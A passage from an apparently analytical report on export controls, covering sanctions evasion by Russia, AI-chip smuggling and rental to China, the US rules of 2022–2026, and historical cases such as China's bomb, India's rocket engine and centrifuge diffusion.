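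Some of this trade probably moved to countries that report less. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes*, which used customs data, found that Russia's imports of restricted industrial goods still fell from $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024, even as new routes appeared through countries such as Gabon and Haiti. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) similarly found, using an economic model, that sanctions aimed at third parties impeded Russia's imports of critical technology. However, if Biden's order had suddenly created a much greater risk for Chinese sellers, the mark-up Russia paid China should have jumped, and it did not.

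Governments have to repeat the threat for it to stay credible. President Trump imposed no new sanctions on Russia in his first nine months back in office, and The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* judges that American enforcement largely stalled. Shipments of some priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in 2025, according to a watchdog report described in Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026). KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (August 2026) found that governments had taken further measures against evasion that year but that the sanctions system as a whole had changed little.

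### The repairs

Each scandal led governments to close some of the gaps it had exposed. In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that every member should adopt a catch-all rule for unlisted goods. Such a rule would have let a supplier state stop metal like the aluminium sold to the Malaysian factory, but only if its officials had known what the metal was for.

In Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council required every state, including those outside the supplier groups, to have export controls and to make it a crime to help non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds even states that never negotiated it. By late 2025, 185 states had reported on what they had done to comply and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee (2025), which oversees the resolution.

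A report to the committee doesn't prove that anyone checks cargo. In March 2026 the committee had six of its nine experts and no agreed chair (Security Council Report, 2026). It had only recently published its first guide to national export controls, and following the guide is voluntary (UNODA, 2026). At an August 2025 debate, some Council members complained of political deadlock, and they disagreed about how to balance export controls against access to peaceful technology (United Nations).

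The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, coordinates searches of suspicious shipments. It has no staff or budget and gives no country a new right to board foreign ships on the high seas. Albright and Hinderstein credit it with the seizure of the BBC China's cargo, but cite the Turkish parts left on board as evidence that it depends heavily on intelligence.

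The joint priority list is the newest fix and perhaps the most practical. It uses ordinary customs codes, so a bank or freight company can check a shipment against it without an engineer. But the codes are broad, and Russia can look for inputs that are not on the list. The European Union (2026) had to restrict more goods used in Russia's war or weapons production, including laboratory glassware and some lubricants.

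### Did leakage defeat the controls?

An export control that leaks can still be worth having, depending on how much the buyer needs. The Soviet shipyard needed only a handful of machines that would last for years, so a few successful lies were enough to get them. Russia uses up chips with every missile it fires, so a control that stops half of them keeps limiting its supply. The controls slowed Libya's purchases of the million parts it needed but did not stop it from getting the single set of blueprints.

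Trade figures are a poor guide to what a buyer receives unless they are adjusted for price and need. Suppose a country spends half as much on restricted parts as before a war, and pays 50 per cent more for each one:

quantity received = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 33 per cent of the pre-war amount

If the war has also raised its needs by half, it gets only 22 per cent of what it would buy without controls. The same fall in spending would be very weak evidence that the controls worked if demand had collapsed for other reasons, such as a recession. The study by Egorov and colleagues is more persuasive than a simple total because it compares restricted goods with others that faced the same war and the same economy.

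For a nuclear programme, the better measure is how long the controls delayed it. This is hard to estimate because nobody can observe when the plant would have started running if the buyer could have shopped openly. The known cases also leave out smugglers who were never caught, which makes the controls look more effective than they were, and governments that were deterred from buying, which makes them look less effective.

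## How AI chips and rented computing reached restricted buyers

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. Chinese buyers have got some through front companies and resellers in third countries, much as Libya and Russia got their parts. They have also been able to rent chips, which buyers of centrifuges never could. A company in Beijing can pay for time on chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, so no controlled goods enter China.

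Developers train large AI models by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. Researchers call the chips' processing capacity "compute" and often measure it in H100-equivalents, one of which is the capacity of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022.

### Rules that kept changing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, has changed the chip rules repeatedly.

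| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the technical limits and covers dozens more countries, plus companies with Chinese parents |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" requires licences worldwide; BIS drops it in May without ever enforcing it |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Washington allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China |
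| May 2026 | New guidance says Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licences too |
| 19 November 2026 | An interim final rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies |

BIS scores a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP). The score multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

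1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The main threshold for calculating speed is 4,800. At first a chip needed a licence only if it passed this threshold and also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions for China that calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. BIS dropped the data-exchange test in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). It also limited performance density, a chip's speed relative to its size, to stop buyers getting round the rule by combining many smaller chips.

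The diffusion rule was the most ambitious attempt to stop restricted buyers from getting AI chips through third countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 allies and partners could buy chips freely, many other countries faced a cap, and the most sensitive countries could expect to be refused. The Trump administration abandoned the rule after protests from industry and some of those partners.

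Abandoning the rule left a gap. BIS controls had covered companies with Chinese parents since 2023, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it was no longer clear which parts of the older guidance still applied. For about a year, Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, according to Financial Express. Nvidia said the May 2026 guidance changed nothing for it, because BIS had already told the company by letter that it needed a licence. The guidance let data centres keep using chips they had already installed.

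### How many chips smugglers moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

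Epoch's researchers reasoned that smugglers must both divert a chip from a lawful supply chain and sell it to someone in China, so they estimated the total once from diversions and once from sales. For the diversion estimate, they collected allegations from indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine tenths of these. The researchers then reduced the figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and divided the result by the share of smuggling they thought had become public.

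Nobody knows that share. Epoch uses a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent (10 to 60 in a footnote), partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. To see how much depends on it, take a discounted total of 130,000:

130,000 ÷ 0.8 = about 160,000

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

130,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1.3 million

These figures are close to those of Epoch's full diversion model, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about undetected cases.

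The resale model multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, most of them small. Epoch assumes that a seller could handle from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600, the total would be 120,000. Epoch estimates that such sellers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which would raise the total to about 146,000. The model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together.

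Epoch averaged random draws from the two models, which makes the final range look more certain than the evidence justifies. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either model alone. Averaging would justify a narrower range if the models' errors were unrelated, but the models share several cases and could both miss the same thing, such as large orders that Chinese companies arranged privately.

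Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's estimate for that year is 169,000. The two estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because Epoch took the resale method and many of its inputs from CNAS.

On Epoch's figures, China would have had less than a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, even with the smuggled chips. The smuggling was substantial, but it did not come close to giving China unrestricted access. It is unclear how much of the shortfall the controls caused, since Chinese companies might not have bought much more in an open market.

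### The cases behind the numbers

C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, used public records to trace some of the routes. It found in Chinese procurement records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Little-known suppliers provided the chips as part of larger contracts. Trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

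Together these are worth about $15 million, a tiny fraction of the billions Epoch estimates. C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low, because it could count only chips named in the documents. Its evidence is good for identifying routes but not for estimating how much moves through them.

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. The indictment does not name the company, which is not a defendant. Prosecutors say a firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that workers repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. They allege that at least $510 million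 worth reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025, but give no total.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive.

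The indictment also says the group passed an end-use check in December 2025 by deception. Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. Nuclear inspectors prepare for dummy fuel assemblies too, but they also measure what is inside. A BIS officer who only reads serial numbers is unlikely to detect the swap.

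Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, remains under investigation. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but the gap alone does not prove it, since some could have been in storage or lawfully resold. BIS opened an inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American agents and Singapore police later checked its premises, and the US Justice Department took over the inquiry as a criminal case. Megaspeed told NPR that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business".

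A smaller case has gone further in court. In Operation Gatekeeper, American investigators pursued a network that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States and shipped them abroad under false descriptions. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. Prosecutors said the company and Hsu had exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. Epoch counts only 1,776 H100s from this case, the number that reached China according to the plea deal. That December, prosecutors announced charges, then unproven, against two other businessmen.

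### Renting instead of smuggling

Smuggling became less necessary once Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exporters from supplying chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold access to them. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

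Companies built data centres to meet the demand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest. Some of those chips served local customers, and some probably went on to China. But data centre owners had little reason to risk prison by smuggling chips to customers in China when they could apparently rent the chips to them legally.

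BIS now says this was often illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as already applying when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. It has advised companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But BIS had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had the power. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued its new rule.

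### What the November 2026 rule does

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s, this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758

or about 750, the rounded figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and about 20 other places, including subsidiaries with a parent there.

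The limit is low compared with what it takes to train the largest models. If 750 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training, they would do about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second and take more than ten years to reach 10^26, the scale BIS used in 2025 to identify the most advanced models. A Chinese company could still train smaller models within the limit, or run finished ones.

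Data centres can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between linked sites, because the rule applies to the combined total at sites that work as one pool. But it sets no obvious limit on renting from several unlinked providers. Renting this way would not help much with training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would work well for running finished models for many users.

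The rule also applies after the sale, whereas ordinary export licensing depends mostly on a decision at the point of sale. If a data centre later starts giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount, its operator needs a licence even if the original export was lawful, according to National Law Review (2026). Operators that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

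Suppliers must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about any forbidden use, as Holland & Knight explain. The restriction also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for Chinese companies. This could close the easiest way round the rule, but only if data centres can recognise front companies, which banks and machine-tool makers have often failed to do. Data centres have some advantage over both, because they can see how much compute a customer uses every day and can cut off its access.

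To counter physical smuggling, BIS added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report their shipments monthly. A similar requirement applies to chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The same rule drops the diffusion rule's control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. That control would have required a licence to export unpublished weights if training the model had taken at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Dropping it changed little in practice because BIS had never enforced it. But American chip rules now restrict the machines that make the most advanced models without specifically restricting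 the finished models, which are much easier to move than a server.

### Checking where a chip is

BIS has few people to enforce these controls. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even a much larger staff could not keep visiting every warehouse, so Congress has looked for ways to check on chips remotely.

One proposal for checking a chip's location is a "ping" test, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, and a smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than that. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 km away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600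 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

This test would have caught the dummy servers, which had no working chips to respond. It can fail if someone extracts the key from a chip. A chip that is disconnected from the internet won't respond either, but inspectors would at least know which chips to look for. The test can't identify the customer, so it can't detect restricted buyers who rent computing. The response from a chip in Malaysia will show that it is in Malaysia, whether it is training a model for a local bank or for a company in Beijing.

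The Chip Security Act would give BIS a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have reached a forbidden destination. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the proposed tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America, which cited MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

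Nvidia's later actions weaken the claim that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November 2026 it said that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for American audits. The software may not stop smugglers, though, because they would try to tamper with it or disconnect the machine, whereas Nvidia's customers mostly want the chips to keep working normally.

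The bill may also allow a much weaker check than pinging. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March 2026 lists periodic on-site audits as one acceptable method. She argues that visits need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the company can move things before the auditors come. The warehouse of dummy servers supports her point.

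The Chip Security Act had not passed by 4 December 2026. The day before, the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A separate bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their evidence, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These rewards could be at least as useful as new hardware. An employee wrote to warn CoCom about the Toshiba sale long before any official noticed it, and a reward might have prompted others to come forward.

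### What Washington licensed for China

While investigators pursued smugglers, the government was approving large sales of slightly older chips. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer must screen its remote users, according to the Federal Register.

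Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these approvals covered more compute than Epoch's central estimate of all the compute smuggled by the end of 2025.

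Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that the House committee that released the figures marked the listed orders "not shipped". Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. But RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that the company had made $2.4 billion in one quarter from licensed chip sales there, so some chips were clearly delivered. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

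China's government has also limited the trade. In July 2025 Washington lifted its ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Beijing then restricted imports of it. Chinese customs also reportedly held up H200s in early 2026. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so lower American sales are not always evidence that American controls worked. Its import limits may also have pushed some Chinese companies that still wanted Nvidia's chips towards smugglers or foreign data centres.

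## What states built for themselves after being denied supplies

China's push to replace American chips illustrates an old objection to export controls, that refusing to sell something teaches the buyer to make it. Counting the years between a refusal and the first home-made version doesn't settle the matter, because the state might have built its own anyway. The delay that a refusal causes is

delay = date of the home-made version − date the state would otherwise have had the technology

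The delay caused by a refusal is the date the state obtained the technology minus the date it would have obtained it without the refusal. A negative result would mean that the refusal sped the state up. Historians can look up the first date but have to guess the second, and they also need to ask whether the home-made version worked well.

### China's bomb after the Soviet break

From 1957 the Soviet Union helped China with uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing and warhead design. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 then alarmed Soviet leaders. Shen and Xia's *Between aid and restriction* dates the break to June 1959, when Nikita Khrushchev went back on his promise to send a model bomb. The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years later.

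China's first atomic bomb was a full-strength weapon, with a yield of 25 kilotons according to Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation*. China tested a hydrogen bomb about 32 months later, a step that had taken the United States more than seven years.

The Soviet refusal came too late to do more than slow China's nuclear programme. The Wilson Center's *Between Aid and Restriction*, a summary of Shen and Xia's research, calls it a significant setback but notes that Soviet aid had already given China a comprehensive nuclear industry. The former head of the institute where Soviet specialists taught said it grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 in two and a half years. Soviet officials later claimed that their help had saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, a defence journal's blog post, rejects this and argues that the aid hindered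 China in the longer term. China did have some talent of its own. Qian Sanqiang, who founded its atomic energy institute, had worked in Paris for over a decade before he returned in 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. But a few physicists could not have run an enrichment plant on their own, so China's programme would probably have taken much longer if Moscow had refused in 1955.

A slightly longer delay might have mattered a great deal. China finished its bomb three years ahead of its own target. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans attributes this to the project leader, Nie Rongzhen, who deferred to his scientists. If Nie had only kept to schedule, the Cultural Revolution would have begun in 1966, before the bomb was ready, and Hymans thinks China would then probably still not have had one by the mid-1970s.

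### India's reactors and its rocket engine

The nuclear device India tested in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Canada suspended its nuclear help within days, leaving a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it, and it entered commercial service in 1981. In 1983 they started up a reactor near Madras that India had built without a foreign partner.

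The Madras reactor started up nine years after the refusal, but construction had begun in 1971, so India was already planning to build its own. The refusal set India back in reactor size. The Madras reactor was rated at about 220 megawatts, when Canada was already running units of more than 700, and India did not start up a 700-megawatt reactor of its own design until 2020. India was also short of uranium. By 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half capacity for lack of fuel, and imports resumed only after the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules that year.

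India took more than twenty years to replace the rocket engine technology it was denied. It needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, to lift heavy satellites into high orbits. In January 1991 it signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for engines and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the sale broke the missile control rules and sanctioned both parties in 1992. In July 1993 Russia withdrew the technology but still agreed to sell finished engines. India's own engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and flew successfully in January 2014, with about the same thrust as the Russian one.

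Even if India would have needed ten years to learn to use the Russian engine technology, the refusal to transfer it delayed India by about another decade. The difficulty of the engine explains only part of that delay. India had seven Russian engines to use up, which made building its own much less urgent. In 1994 police also arrested the project's head, Nambi Narayanan, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. The refusal did little for security, because liquid hydrogen boils at −253°C and a missile fuelled with it could not stand ready for long.

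### The supercomputer that refusal did not create

In April 2015 Intel confirmed that the US government had refused it a licence to sell processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using processors designed in China. It performed 93 quadrillion calculations a second on the standard ranking test, compared with 34 quadrillion for Tianhe-2.

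TaihuLight would probably have appeared at about the same time if Intel had got its licence, although critics of export controls often cite it as proof that the refusal backfired. It appeared 14 months after the refusal, which is too short a time to design a new processor and build a supercomputer around it. The same family of Chinese processors had powered a machine in 2011, and Washington did not blacklist the processors' designers until 2019.

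Tianhe-2 is a better test of the effect of denying supplies than TaihuLight. Its operators replaced the Intel parts they had hoped to buy with a Chinese accelerator, and by June 2018 the machine had roughly the peak speed they had wanted for 2015, so the refusal delayed them by about three years. TaihuLight was less impressive than its ranking suggested, because it was slower than the older Tianhe-2 on a second benchmark that depends more on moving data than on raw arithmetic.

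### Can most states build a centrifuge?

China and India both had large scientific establishments behind their projects. Kemp (2014) claims more broadly, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, that nearly every state could now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could catch.

A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving the gas at the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had worked on a short, simple centrifuge in the Soviet programme, and he reproduced it in Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Anyone could obtain his final report. The US Atomic Energy Commission then funded a project to find out how easily other countries could do the same. According to Kemp, whom the National Security Archive cites, a team of no more than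 15 people mastered the technology within 15 months.

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had been a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries succeeded with what he considers minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He concludes that governments should worry less about supplies and more about why states want the bomb.

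One working centrifuge is still a long way from a bomb. Making a significant quantity of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment takes about 5,400 units of separation work, and Zippe's machine did about 0.43 units a year:

5,400 ÷ 0.43 = about 12,500 machines running for a year

A longer and faster German version did about one unit, so 5,400 machines would still be needed. They have to run together for months, with gas passing from one to the next. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports that American studies from 1960 had already identified this as an important part of the time a country would need.

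Whole weapons projects also have a very different record from the centrifuge projects Kemp studied. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans counted 17 dedicated attempts to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. If technology were the main obstacle, later projects should have gone faster. Hymans blames leaders who bullied their scientists and rewarded flattery. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without enriching any uranium to weapons grade.

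His count overstates the technical difficulty, though. He counts South Korea as a failure, but American pressure did much to end that programme. Later projects also faced more suspicion and tighter controls than the early ones, even if the inspections of the 1970s and 1980s were weak.

Foreign help could also slow a centrifuge program down. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that A. Q. Khan stole plans for a complicated centrifuge that its European owners had already abandoned. Pakistan needed six years to get its version working, whereas the simple home-grown designs in Kemp's study took two years on average. Export controls could therefore speed up a program if they push a government from a bad foreign design to a simple one.

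Kemp and Hymans can both be right. A competent government can probably build the machines even if suppliers refuse to sell to it, but many governments that want a bomb are incompetent. Kemp concedes that weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. Export controls are therefore useful but limited. They delay badly run programmes most, and these programmes also depend most on imports.

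### How an AI chip is made

China has money and plenty of engineers, but making AI chips is much harder than copying a centrifuge. It takes five main steps, and foreign companies lead in all of them except perhaps the last.

*Design software* lets engineers lay out billions of transistors and check the layout against a factory's rules. Three companies, two American and one German-owned, dominate the market. The US government stopped their sales to China in May 2025 and allowed them again that July. Chinese software covers only part of the work for the most advanced chips.

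*Lithography* prints the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer with light. The newest factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Chinese factories use ASML's older machines, which use 193-nanometre light, and print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass costs money and can be misaligned with the earlier ones.

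Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from a prototype to mass production, although a team following a proven approach should need less time.

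*Fabrication* turns the printed wafer into working chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that fewer than half the chips made with the 7-nanometre process at SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips, TSMC would get 54 good ones and SMIC fewer than 30. Each usable SMIC chip would then cost at least 1.8 times as much, assuming a wafer costs the same to process at both companies.

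*High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor quickly. Two Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only a couple of years behind in ordinary memory but had shipped very little HBM by September 2025.

*Packaging* joins the processor and its memory into one unit. China has large packaging companies, and this is probably its strongest step.

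### How Chinese are Huawei's chips?

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 for 2024, which Patel and colleagues think is far too low.

Many of these chips had foreign parts inside. Despite the controls, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the bare processors, from TSMC. Its best model, the 910C, joins two dies, and the 910B has one. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 910Cs in 2025, and most of the 2024 output was 910Bs:

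dies for 2025 = 653,000 × 2 + 152,000 = about 1.5 million

dies for 2024 = a little over 0.5 million

In principle, Huawei could have used Taiwanese dies for every Ascend chip it made in those two years and had some dies left over. SMIC did make some of the chips, and Patel and colleagues thought it would soon have enough capacity to make millions of them.

They saw memory as the real limit. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In that month, they estimate, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. China's total came to 13 million, and a 910C needs eight:

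13 million ÷ 8 = about 1.6 million chips

They expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. CXMT would then make perhaps 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, so Huawei's output would fall by more than half. However, Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to increase production to about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and Huawei announced that its coming models would use its own memory.

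ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written in early 2026, estimates the total compute from Chinese chip companies at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. That is roughly half of the AI compute inside China and a third of what Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the total. But the total counts Huawei's Ascend chips as Chinese even when they contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so it is a better measure of Chinese design than of Chinese production.

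Huawei's products also lag behind Western ones in quality. On paper, Huawei's 910C chip does about a third as many calculations per second as Nvidia's B200, the leading Western chip of 2024. Developers also complain that Huawei's software crashes often and is poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware.

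### Did the controls hold China back or build its industry?

People who think the controls work point to the shortage of memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough memory, Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since it assumes that all of China's advanced chipmaking capacity went into Ascends. It also assumes that customers would have wanted 5 million Ascends even though, without controls, they could have bought Nvidia's chips.

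Critics reply that Huawei has those customers only because of the controls. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 per cent. Huawei could no longer use TSMC openly, so it became one of SMIC's most important customers, and the two now do research together. Huawei also went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

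China would have tried to build its own chip industry even without export controls on AI chips. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, years before those controls began. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy domestic chips while better foreign ones were on sale. The controls gave them a reason, and Beijing's own limits on imports of Nvidia chips have since given them another.

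Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market, while a ban on lithography machines and memory makes it hard for them to meet that market's demand. Selling China finished chips while refusing it the tools to make them would, in theory, harm its chip industry most. But it would also immediately give Chinese AI developers more compute, which the chip controls were meant to prevent.

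The controls have hurt many American suppliers. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that affected companies lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and that their profits and employment fell. They found no sign that the companies made up for these losses by moving their supply chains home or to friendly countries. Makers of chipmaking equipment did better for a while because Chinese customers rushed to buy before each new rule. Several Japanese suppliers came to earn more than 40 per cent of their revenue in China.

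There is less evidence on Chinese research. Huawei's spending on research and development rose from 132 billion yuan in 2019, when Washington blacklisted it, to 180 billion in 2024, although its revenue was almost the same in both years. Much of the money went on reinventing things that Huawei used to buy, which left less for anything new. This weakens any claim by critics that the increase proves the controls stimulated innovation.

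### What predicts a short delay

The last column of the table is a judgement about what would have happened without the refusal.

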